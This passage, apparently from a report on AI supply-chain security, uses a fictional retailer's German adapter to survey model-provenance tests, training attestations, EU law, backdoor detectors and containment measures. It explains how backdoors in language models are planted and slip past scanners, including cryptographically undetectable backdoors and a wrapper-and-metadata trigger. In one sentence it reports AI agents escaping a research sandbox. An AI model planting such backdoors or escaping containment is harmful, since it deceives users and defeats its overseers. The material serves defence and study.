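The chat template has its own row because integrity checks rarely cover templates and configuration files, as *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* points out.

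Calder has largely verified which files it has, but little about how other people made them. It could partly check the adapter's declared base model by running the adapter. An adapter made for an unrelated model would probably produce nonsense, but one made for a fine-tuned version of Calder's base model might work well enough to hide the mismatch.

Even an unverified bill of materials is useful after an incident. If the laboratory withdrew its base model, Calder could search its bills for the model's hash instead of asking each team what it had installed.

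### Checking data collected from the web

Published hashes can reveal when the buyer of an expired domain has replaced its content, but a page's hash also changes after legitimate edits, such as a price correction or a redesign.

As an illustration, suppose a dataset lists one million pages, and in a year their owners change 200,000 for ordinary reasons while attackers change 250. A strict hash check would reject all 200,250 changed pages, of which about 0.12% are malicious, and the dataset would lose a fifth of its pages. If pages kept changing at that rate, only about 51% (0.8^3) would still match after three years. Those would tend to be pages nobody updates, so the remaining data would also be older.

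A looser comparison that ignores small changes would keep more pages, but an attacker may need to add only a sentence.

A dated snapshot avoids the problem by storing the content itself, so everyone who trains on it gets the same bytes. Whoever compiles the dataset must then handle storage, copyright and privacy, and, as with Wikipedia, the snapshot keeps any poison that was online when it was taken. Comparing two snapshots taken weeks apart can reveal pages that changed briefly, but the data is then less current.

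Source records are useful for both training data and retrieval corpora. Suppose a developer records each document's URL, download date, hash and contributor, and later learns that a domain changed owners in March. The developer can then find everything downloaded from that domain since the change and remove it, but this doesn't repair a model already trained on those documents.

OpenSSF (2025) presented a way to extend its model-signing project to datasets and related files, with all their hashes in one list. This would let Calder confirm that a model and a dataset were the ones its supplier had released together, but not that the supplier had trained the model on that dataset.

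### Testing whether one model descends from another

A publisher may want to hide a model's parent, for example to avoid the parent's licence terms. Researchers have developed statistical tests that look for traces of the parent in the derived model.

The test by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, needs only the ability to send questions to the models. It gives the suspected parent f and the suspected child g the same T random prompts, chosen so that the next token is hard to guess, and measures how often their next tokens agree:

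μ = (number of prompts on which f and g give the same token) / T

Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test repeats the measurement with control models known not to be the parent. It reports a match only if f agrees with g significantly more often than every control does.

For example, suppose f agrees with g on 50% of 3,000 prompts, and the closest control agrees on 40%. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 3,000) ≈ 0.0128, so the gap of 0.10 is almost eight standard errors, far too large to be chance. The test also corrects for the number of controls, because each extra comparison makes a false result more likely.

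Nikolić and colleagues tried this test on two collections totaling more than 600 Hugging Face models, all with at most 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the matches the test reported were correct (its precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the true parent–child pairs (its recall). More prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test began to detect weaker similarities between unrelated models.

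Precision depended heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls, it fell to 55% on the collection of general-purpose models and below 10% on the more varied one. Most models in the varied collection were derived from others, so precision could be lower in a search where true descendants are rare. The researchers didn't test the method against deliberately disguised models. *Stemma* (2026) warns that signals based on particular responses can also change with the prompt, deployment or further training.

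Similar answers can also mislead. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that independently trained models with similar training data can resemble each other more than a parent resembles its child. The paper's test looks for a trace of the order of the parent's training data. A model remembers recent examples slightly better than earlier ones, and fine-tuning doesn't completely erase this pattern.

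The tester measures the probability that the suspected child model assigns to each of the parent's training examples, then correlates those probabilities with the examples' order in the parent's training. If the parent's developer shuffled the data and the two models are unrelated, any correlation is due to chance, so the tester can calculate the exact probability of one that strong. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, that probability was around one in 100 million or lower.

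However, the tester needs the parent's training examples in their original order, which few commercial developers would release. The researchers also adapted the method to work from the suspected child's text alone. One version needed only a few hundred tokens but required retraining part of the parent, while the other required no retraining but needed several hundred thousand tokens.

### Comparing weights directly

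When both models' weights are available, a tester can compare their hidden units, the intermediate values each layer calculates. Training begins with random weights, so the 57th unit in one model has no reason to resemble the 57th in a separately trained model. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but leaves them in the same positions. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and check whether the matched units occupy the same positions.

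The test identified all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 design. One of those models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, was derived from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

Someone can hide a model's origin from this version by shuffling the hidden units and reordering the connected weights to match, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues made a second version that realigns the units before comparing them. It also works on models with different designs, and it still recognised related models after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch. It doesn't give an exact probability of error, although its results on 141 unrelated pairs behaved as an exact test's would.

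| Test | Access needed | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | Questions to the suspected parent, child and controls | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall | Poor controls; untested against disguise |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The parent's ordered training data, and token probabilities from the child | Very strong evidence in all but six of 40+ cases | Developers usually keep the data secret |
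| Zhu and colleagues, exact version | Both models' weights, with the same design | Found all 69 related pairs | Shuffling the hidden units |
| Zhu and colleagues, second version | Both models' weights | Separated related from unrelated models, even after retraining of whole layers | No exact error probability |

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) traces models by comparing the internal patterns with which they refuse requests. These patterns remained similar after quantization, fine-tuning, merging and the addition of adapters, but attacks that break a model's safety training could disrupt them. *SELF* (2025) compares weights instead. An attempt to evade it by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B badly damaged the model but changed its fingerprint only slightly. Both teams tested their own methods, and *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that existing approaches can fail to trace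 lineage in many cases, so a negative result shouldn't clear a suspicious model.

Comparing weights also misses a parent model if only its outputs were used to train the student. Zhu and colleagues count a student as independent if its developer trained it from scratch on a teacher's outputs. The student's weights may contain nothing from the teacher's, but the poisoned traces and question-and-answer sets described earlier show that harmful behaviour can still be transferred this way. Even a perfect test for identifying the German adapter's parent wouldn't reveal the 200 extra training examples.

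### Proving what went into a training run

Calder might ask a supplier to prove that its training data didn't include a particular document. Meiklejohn and colleagues designed a way to prove this without showing Calder the data.

The supplier hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one value remains. It publishes that value before anyone asks a question. To prove that an entry is present, it supplies only the hashes along the path from that entry to the final value. With 100 million entries, an evenly balanced tree would have about 27 levels, so the proof is short. Each entry has a fixed place, so the supplier can also prove that an entry is absent. To avoid revealing neighbouring entries, the design calculates the places with a secret key and hides the contents.

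Preparing 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and checking one took tens of microseconds. But a proof of absence applies only to an exact entry, so if an attacker changed one word of a poisoned document, Calder would have to know the new wording to ask about it.

The supplier could also prepare the list from a clean dataset and train on a different one. Ruling this out requires a training attestation that connects the data, the training program and the finished weights. Meiklejohn and colleagues discuss three possible forms:

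- The supplier gives a trusted inspector a record of the training run and the data. This reveals the data to the inspector.
- The supplier publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. As of 2025, no such system could handle large models with reasonable proof sizes and computing times.
- The supplier trains the model on protected hardware that signs a statement about the run. The researchers leave this to future work.

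*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes matching each claim about a model's training or release with a control that enforces it. The four-page paper describes how to evaluate the idea but provides no evidence that it works.

An attestation could be accurate even if the training data was poisoned. The adapter's maker could prove that the data had a certain hash, but that data would still include the 200 bad examples. The proof becomes useful when someone independent can inspect the dataset with that hash.

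### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have security measures that, where appropriate, prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attempts to poison training data or the pre-trained components used in training. It doesn't prescribe hashes, bills of materials or tests of whether one model was derived from another. If providers of high-risk systems train models, Article 10 requires their data management to cover where the data came from.

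The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A website assistant like Calder's probably falls into neither group.

Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, even if they release the model as open source. A summary can list the main sources, but Calder can't use it to check an individual document.

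The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to requiring a bill of materials. Makers of products with digital elements will have to list at least the software packages their products directly depend on. The Act's main duties are due to apply from 11 December 2027. Calder would probably need such a list for an internet-connected thermostat, but the law doesn't require the list to include training data or to be public.

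*AI Data Security* (2025), non-binding guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries, recommends tracking where data came from, using hashes to check that it hasn't been altered, and digitally signing authorised changes.

### Whether records should be mandatory

The main argument for compulsory records is that few publishers supply evidence voluntarily. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of the models on Hugging Face used its optional signing feature. PyPI dropped its optional signatures because few people used them and many of the signatures couldn't be verified. By contrast, Maven Central, the main catalogue for Java packages, requires a signature on every package. Makers of components do the work of documenting them, but users further down the chain get most of the benefit, so makers have little reason to do enough on their own.

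Hashing and signing a model takes little time relative to its size. On a powerful server, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed an 8-billion-parameter model in 1.5 seconds and a 405-billion-parameter one in about 32 minutes, nearly all of it spent on hashing. Full lineage records take far more work, because somebody has to find and check the information for every upstream artifact, and Olmo 3 Instruct alone has hundreds. Meiklejohn and colleagues also warn that transparency measures could become a box-ticking exercise that gives users false confidence.

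A stronger objection is that a detailed list of training data could reveal trade secrets or personal information, and a public list of software versions could help an attacker look for known flaws. Regulators could reduce both risks by letting suppliers give the details only to customers or inspectors. Suppliers could use the cryptographic commitments to answer narrow questions about secret data, but these can't yet replace an inspection.

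Open-source developers often work without pay or a contract, and having to write extensive documentation could make some of them stop publishing. Article 25 of the AI Act partly addresses this concern. It requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information they will provide, but exempts free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. The exemption would probably cover the German adapter, the component whose origin Calder knows least about.

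A reasonable compromise would be to require commercial suppliers to list their components and say which entries they have verified. Platforms such as Hugging Face could automatically generate hashes and record the publishing account. They could also ask every publisher to name a parent model or state that it is unknown. A hobbyist could answer in a minute, and Calder could decide whether to accept a component with an unknown parent.

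## Testing behaviour and limiting the damage

Even if the maker of Calder's German adapter named the parent model, published every training example and proved that the adapter came from them, Calder still wouldn't know what the adapter does when a customer types an unusual phrase. Its engineers would have to run the adapter or examine its weights to find out.

### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

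Calder's engineers might write 2,000 typical questions and check the answers. If the trigger is a phrase that turns up in one genuine question in a million, the chance that their test contains it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^2,000 ≈ 0.2%.

A test with a million questions would have about a 63% chance of including the trigger phrase, and somebody would still have to notice that the answer was wrong. The attacker, however, can type the phrase whenever they like.

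Testing the whole assistant as it will be deployed can expose a backdoor that activates when a tool is present or when two adapters are merged. It won't expose one triggered by a rare phrase, so researchers have built detectors that look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

### How the detectors work

Trigger inversion searches for a hidden trigger by starting from the harmful output. The tester picks an output that an attacker might want, and software keeps altering a short string until adding it to many unrelated questions makes the model produce that output. The resulting string may be the trigger.

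Weight analysis checks a model for backdoors without running it. Software calculates statistics from the weights, and a classifier trained on known clean and backdoored models flags the new model if its statistics look unusual.

Other detectors read activations, the intermediate values a model calculates as it processes text. The simplest kind is a linear probe. The tester averages the activations from texts that set off the backdoor, does the same for texts that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

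d = mean(backdoor active) − mean(backdoor inactive)

For a new text with activations a, the probe calculates the dot product a·d and raises an alarm if it exceeds a chosen threshold.

### The TrojAI results

The TrojAI programme gave research teams clean and backdoored models for developing detectors, then tested the detectors on models the teams hadn't seen. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, though it requires a lot of computation. Weight analysis was much faster and worked best on small models when the team had comparable clean and backdoored examples. In large models, a backdoor's effect on the weight statistics was too small to stand out.

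The programme scored detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. In a 2024 round on language models, where every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time, the best detectors from four teams scored 1. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the scores fell, at worst to roughly 0.5.

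Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and the median drop was less than 0.05 in an earlier round on question-answering models. But an attacker may accept a backdoor that works less than half the time, so a perfect score on reliable backdoors provides little reassurance.

Detectors also tended to learn the peculiarities of the models they were developed on. Many were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), and Calder wouldn't know those settings for a stranger's adapter. "Natural" trojans caused false alarms throughout the programme. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team.

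The evaluators also trained linear probes on 40 language models. For each backdoor, they used the probe from the best-performing layer, and these probes had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. The signal was usually clear by the fourth of 32 layers. Probes did better when the attacker's text came straight after the trigger (0.998 on average) than when it could appear anywhere later (0.865). The results show that an active backdoor leaves a trace inside the model, but the evaluators had trained each probe on examples that contained the trigger, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't have built these probes.

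Other probes have avoided that requirement. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which probes scored above 0.99 on sleeper-agent models. Some of those probes were built from generic pairs of contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger. Calder could use such a probe as an alarm while the assistant is running. The evidence comes from backdoors that researchers had planted themselves, and a different backdoor might not leave the same trace.

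### Newer scanners for language models

*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner, which relies on a model's tendency to memorise its training data. The scanner gets the model to reproduce poisoned examples, looks for strings that recur in them, and ranks these by how they affect the model's output and its attention layers. It detected 36 of 41 models (87.8%) with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

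The method depends on the model reproducing the poisoned examples in its output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a model with a backdoor that made it write obsessively about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts with no prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. They tested only this step, so the result doesn't measure how often the full scanner would fail.

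A scanner that searches for trigger strings also can't find a trigger that isn't a string. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a published scanner on 18 models poisoned so that a particular task, such as a type of question, set off the behaviour. The scanner got the models to display the behaviour but extracted no trigger-like strings. The study also included four public models that did have string triggers. The scanner produced trigger-like strings from only two of these, and ranked the true trigger first on one.

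In the largest of these tests, *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed a defender much like Calder, who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison. Three trigger-inversion methods never recovered a planted trigger and produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

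A simple look-up did much better. The researchers tried every entry in a list of about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, testing each on about 150 prompts. The trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. The search took some 3.6 million prompts per model, even though the test helped the defender a great deal: the list included the trigger, and the software inserted each entry where the attacker had placed the trigger in training. If the trigger were two unknown tokens, the defender would have to try 576 million pairs.

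Hughes and colleagues found one sign of a backdoor that testers can detect without the trigger. Some backdoored models became easy to jailbreak with many different strings, which would give Calder a reason to distrust a model even if nobody could identify the fault.

| Detector | What the tester needs | Result | On different attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best TrojAI detectors for language models | The weights, and sets of clean and backdoored models | ROC-AUC of 1.0 | As low as guessing on 12 models with less reliable backdoors |
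| TrojAI linear probes | The weights, and texts containing the trigger | Mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 | Not tested on unknown triggers |
| Trigger in the Haystack | The weights | Found 36 of 41, with no false alarms on 13 clean models | May miss triggers that vary or depend on context |
| Scanner tested in *Localize-and-Detect* | The weights | Ranked the true trigger first on a public model | Found no trigger in 18 models poisoned by task |
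| *ToxScreen* look-up | The behaviour of concern, the trigger's position, and a list that includes it | Found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well | Can't find a trigger that isn't on the list |

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better detectors would help, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can achieve. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it, without the bank finding out. The paper gives two ways to do this.

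One backdoor uses digital signatures and works with any classifier. The company adds a part that reads some of an application's digits as a message and others as a signature on that message, and overrides the model's decision if the signature is valid. Only someone with the private key can make a valid signature, so the bank could test the model for years without finding an application that the backdoor affects. The proof assumes only that some calculations are easy to do and infeasible to reverse, as nearly all modern cryptography does. It covers a bank that can only submit applications and see the decisions. A bank that examined the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, which the researchers did not try to hide.

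The other method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It works on a simple kind of network that passes the input through many randomly chosen cosine functions and then learns how much weight to give each. The company trains the network honestly but cheats when it draws the random numbers. It chooses them so that adding a secret vector to any input moves every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign:

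cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu)

When every cosine changes sign, their weighted sum does too, and a refusal becomes an approval. The bank could tell these numbers from ordinary random ones only by solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. The researchers also built a similar backdoor for another simple network, this time assuming that a different problem, sparse PCA, is hard.

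If the cryptographic assumptions hold, this rules out a scanner that could certify any model from any untrusted trainer. Proof that the supplier ran the right training program on the right data wouldn't be enough either, unless it also covered the random numbers used in training.

The theorem is much less relevant to the attacks that Calder is likely to face. The proof about examining the weights applies to networks with one hidden layer whose random numbers stay fixed. Developers of language models then adjust almost every weight in many layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive that. The theorem also assumes that the attacker trains the model. Somebody who plants 250 web pages doesn't control the random numbers, and Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces. So the theorem is not evidence that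 the backdoors already in circulation are undetectable.

A defender can also weaken a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe averaging a classifier's decisions over many slightly altered copies of each input, which cancels the effect of any change an attacker makes to the input that is smaller than the alterations. An attacker who knows the size of the alterations can make a bigger change.

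### False alarms among 3.3 million repositories

Even a very accurate scanner would be hard to use on a whole platform, because nearly all models are innocent. Suppose Hugging Face ran a scanner with a false-positive rate of 0.1% on the 3,273,389 repositories in Düzgün's survey, and that it caught all five of the malicious ones he found:

- false alarms: 3,273,384 × 0.001 ≈ 3,270
- correct alarms: 5
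- share of alarms that are correct: 5 / 3,275 ≈ 0.15%

If checking each alarm took an hour, one person would need well over a year and a half of full-time work to find the five. There may be more than five, because Düzgün looked for malicious templates and hidden programs, and nobody knows how many repositories have backdoors in their weights. If 500 did, about 13% of the alarms would be correct.

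No scanner described here has been shown to have a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1%. A scanner that raises no false alarms on 13 clean models could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 21% (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

Running a second scanner on the flagged models would reduce 3,270 false alarms to about three if the two scanners' mistakes were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a model with a "natural" trojan could set off both.

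Calder is in a better position than the platform, since it has one adapter to check and some reason to worry about it. Suppose its engineers put the chance of a backdoor at 1%, and that their scanner catches 87.8% of backdoors and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean adapters. If it raises an alarm, the chance of a backdoor rises to

(0.01 × 0.878) / (0.01 × 0.878 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 90%.

If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 0.12%. Both figures assume that a backdoor in this adapter would resemble the ones used to test the scanner.

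### Files that are harmful only together

A scanner can also miss an attack because it examines one file at a time. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* studies an attacker who can publish or alter a model's wrapper and metadata file somewhere that developers trust. The wrapper is the code that prepares the model's input and formats its output, and the metadata file holds the wrapper's settings. The attacker can't change the model's weights or run other programs on the victim's computer.

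The researchers put a hidden marker in the wrapper and two hashes in the metadata, one of the marker and one of the wrapper. Making the marker's hash requires a secret key. When the application runs, the wrapper recalculates both hashes and alters the model's answer only if both match. Scanning the metadata reveals no readable condition, and scanning the wrapper doesn't reveal what would satisfy the check.

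The mechanism worked on all fifteen models tested, which isn't surprising, since the wrapper acts after the model has finished. The alterations were harmless, such as an added banner. In the five main tests, the altered text got through in 91% to 100% of cases without any defence and in 68% to 82% with one. Scanning may have contributed little to that reduction, because the altered text got through nearly as often when the wrapper was scanned (71% to 78%) as when only the model was signed and the wrapper and metadata were left unchecked (75% to 82%).

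The practical threat is narrower than these rates suggest. The key isn't in the published files, so it has to be in the running application's settings. Someone who can only publish files wouldn't normally control those settings. A careful reviewer might also wonder why code for formatting answers needs a secret key.

The experiment shows why Calder can't approve the parts of a download separately and assume that the whole is safe. Besides checking the signature on the complete folder, Calder should test the folder with the settings used in service, because the wrapper would behave normally on an engineer's laptop that doesn't have the key.

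The paper also proposes comparing the wrapper with a trusted hash every time the application runs. This blocks later changes, provided the trusted hash didn't come from the attacker's copy.

### Limiting what a bad component can reach

None of these tests can rule out that the German adapter is malicious, so Calder has to plan for that possibility. Reese and colleagues likewise advise organisations to combine several safeguards instead of relying on a detector.

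The basic precaution is least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its job requires. Calder's model needs to request returns, but it doesn't need to choose where the parcels go. Ordinary software can take the address from a fixed setting and check that the order belongs to the customer in the conversation. If a backdoor makes the model write a different address, the software ignores that address.

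The engineers first open a new model or adapter on an isolated machine with no keys, customer data or network connection. They save the weights in a format that can't contain code, copy out that file and a chat template they have read, then erase the machine. This protects Calder only as long as the isolation holds, and in July OpenAI's agents got out of a research sandbox.

The network rules for the live system can be just as strict. The assistant's server needs to reach the gateway and the courier, and the gateway needs to reach the model provider. The rules have to cover the lookups that turn website names into addresses as well as ordinary traffic. Haryati and Zychlinski recommend logging those lookups and planting fake secrets to reveal attempted thefts.

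Each application should also have its own provider key, with its own spending limit, and Calder should keep a list of where every key is stored. Calder could run a second gateway for its programmers' coding agents, so that a break-in at one gateway wouldn't expose the keys and conversations in the other.

### Updating in stages and rolling back

In a staged update, a small share of customers gets the new version before everyone else. If Calder's assistant handles 2,000 conversations a day and the engineers take two days to notice that a new adapter gives bad advice, a full release affects 4,000 conversations, while a release to 5% of customers affects 200. The trial version should run on its own machine with its own keys, because malware can steal secrets from a single installation.

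Calder can quickly roll back to the last version that worked only if it has kept that version of everything, including the template, documents, tool descriptions and settings. It should restore them together, because an old adapter may not work with a newer base model.

| Measure | Harm it contains at Calder | Harm it doesn't contain |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | A backdoor that redirects returns or tries to use the refund system | Wrong answers, and misuse of permitted actions, such as booking returns nobody asked for |
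| Isolated loading | Code in a model file that looks for keys or customer data | A backdoor in the weights, which acts later |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Malware that sends data to the attacker's server | Data sent to an approved destination, such as a dishonest courier |
| Separate keys | A stolen key, which works for one application up to its limit | A break-in at a gateway, which exposes every key stored there |
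| Staged updates | An obvious fault, which reaches fewer customers | A trigger that nobody uses during the trial, and changes on the courier's own server |
| Rollback | A bad update that would otherwise stay in service | Stolen data, advice already given, and faults the old version shares |

None of the six measures stops the assistant from telling a customer to set a boiler to 2.5 bar. Calder could reduce that risk by not letting the model supply safety-critical figures. Ordinary software would insert the pressure from a table that engineers had checked against the printed manuals, and the model would write only the text around it. The table won't include every old boiler, so the assistant would have to refer some customers to a person.

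After an attack, Calder should disconnect the affected machines and save their logs, then cancel every key those machines could have reached, and then restore the old version. If it restores first, the attacker can return with the same keys. Calder should also rebuild the machines instead of just uninstalling the bad component.

Restoring the software doesn't correct the pressure in a customer's boiler. To identify which customers to warn, Calder needs a record of which version of the assistant handled each conversation.
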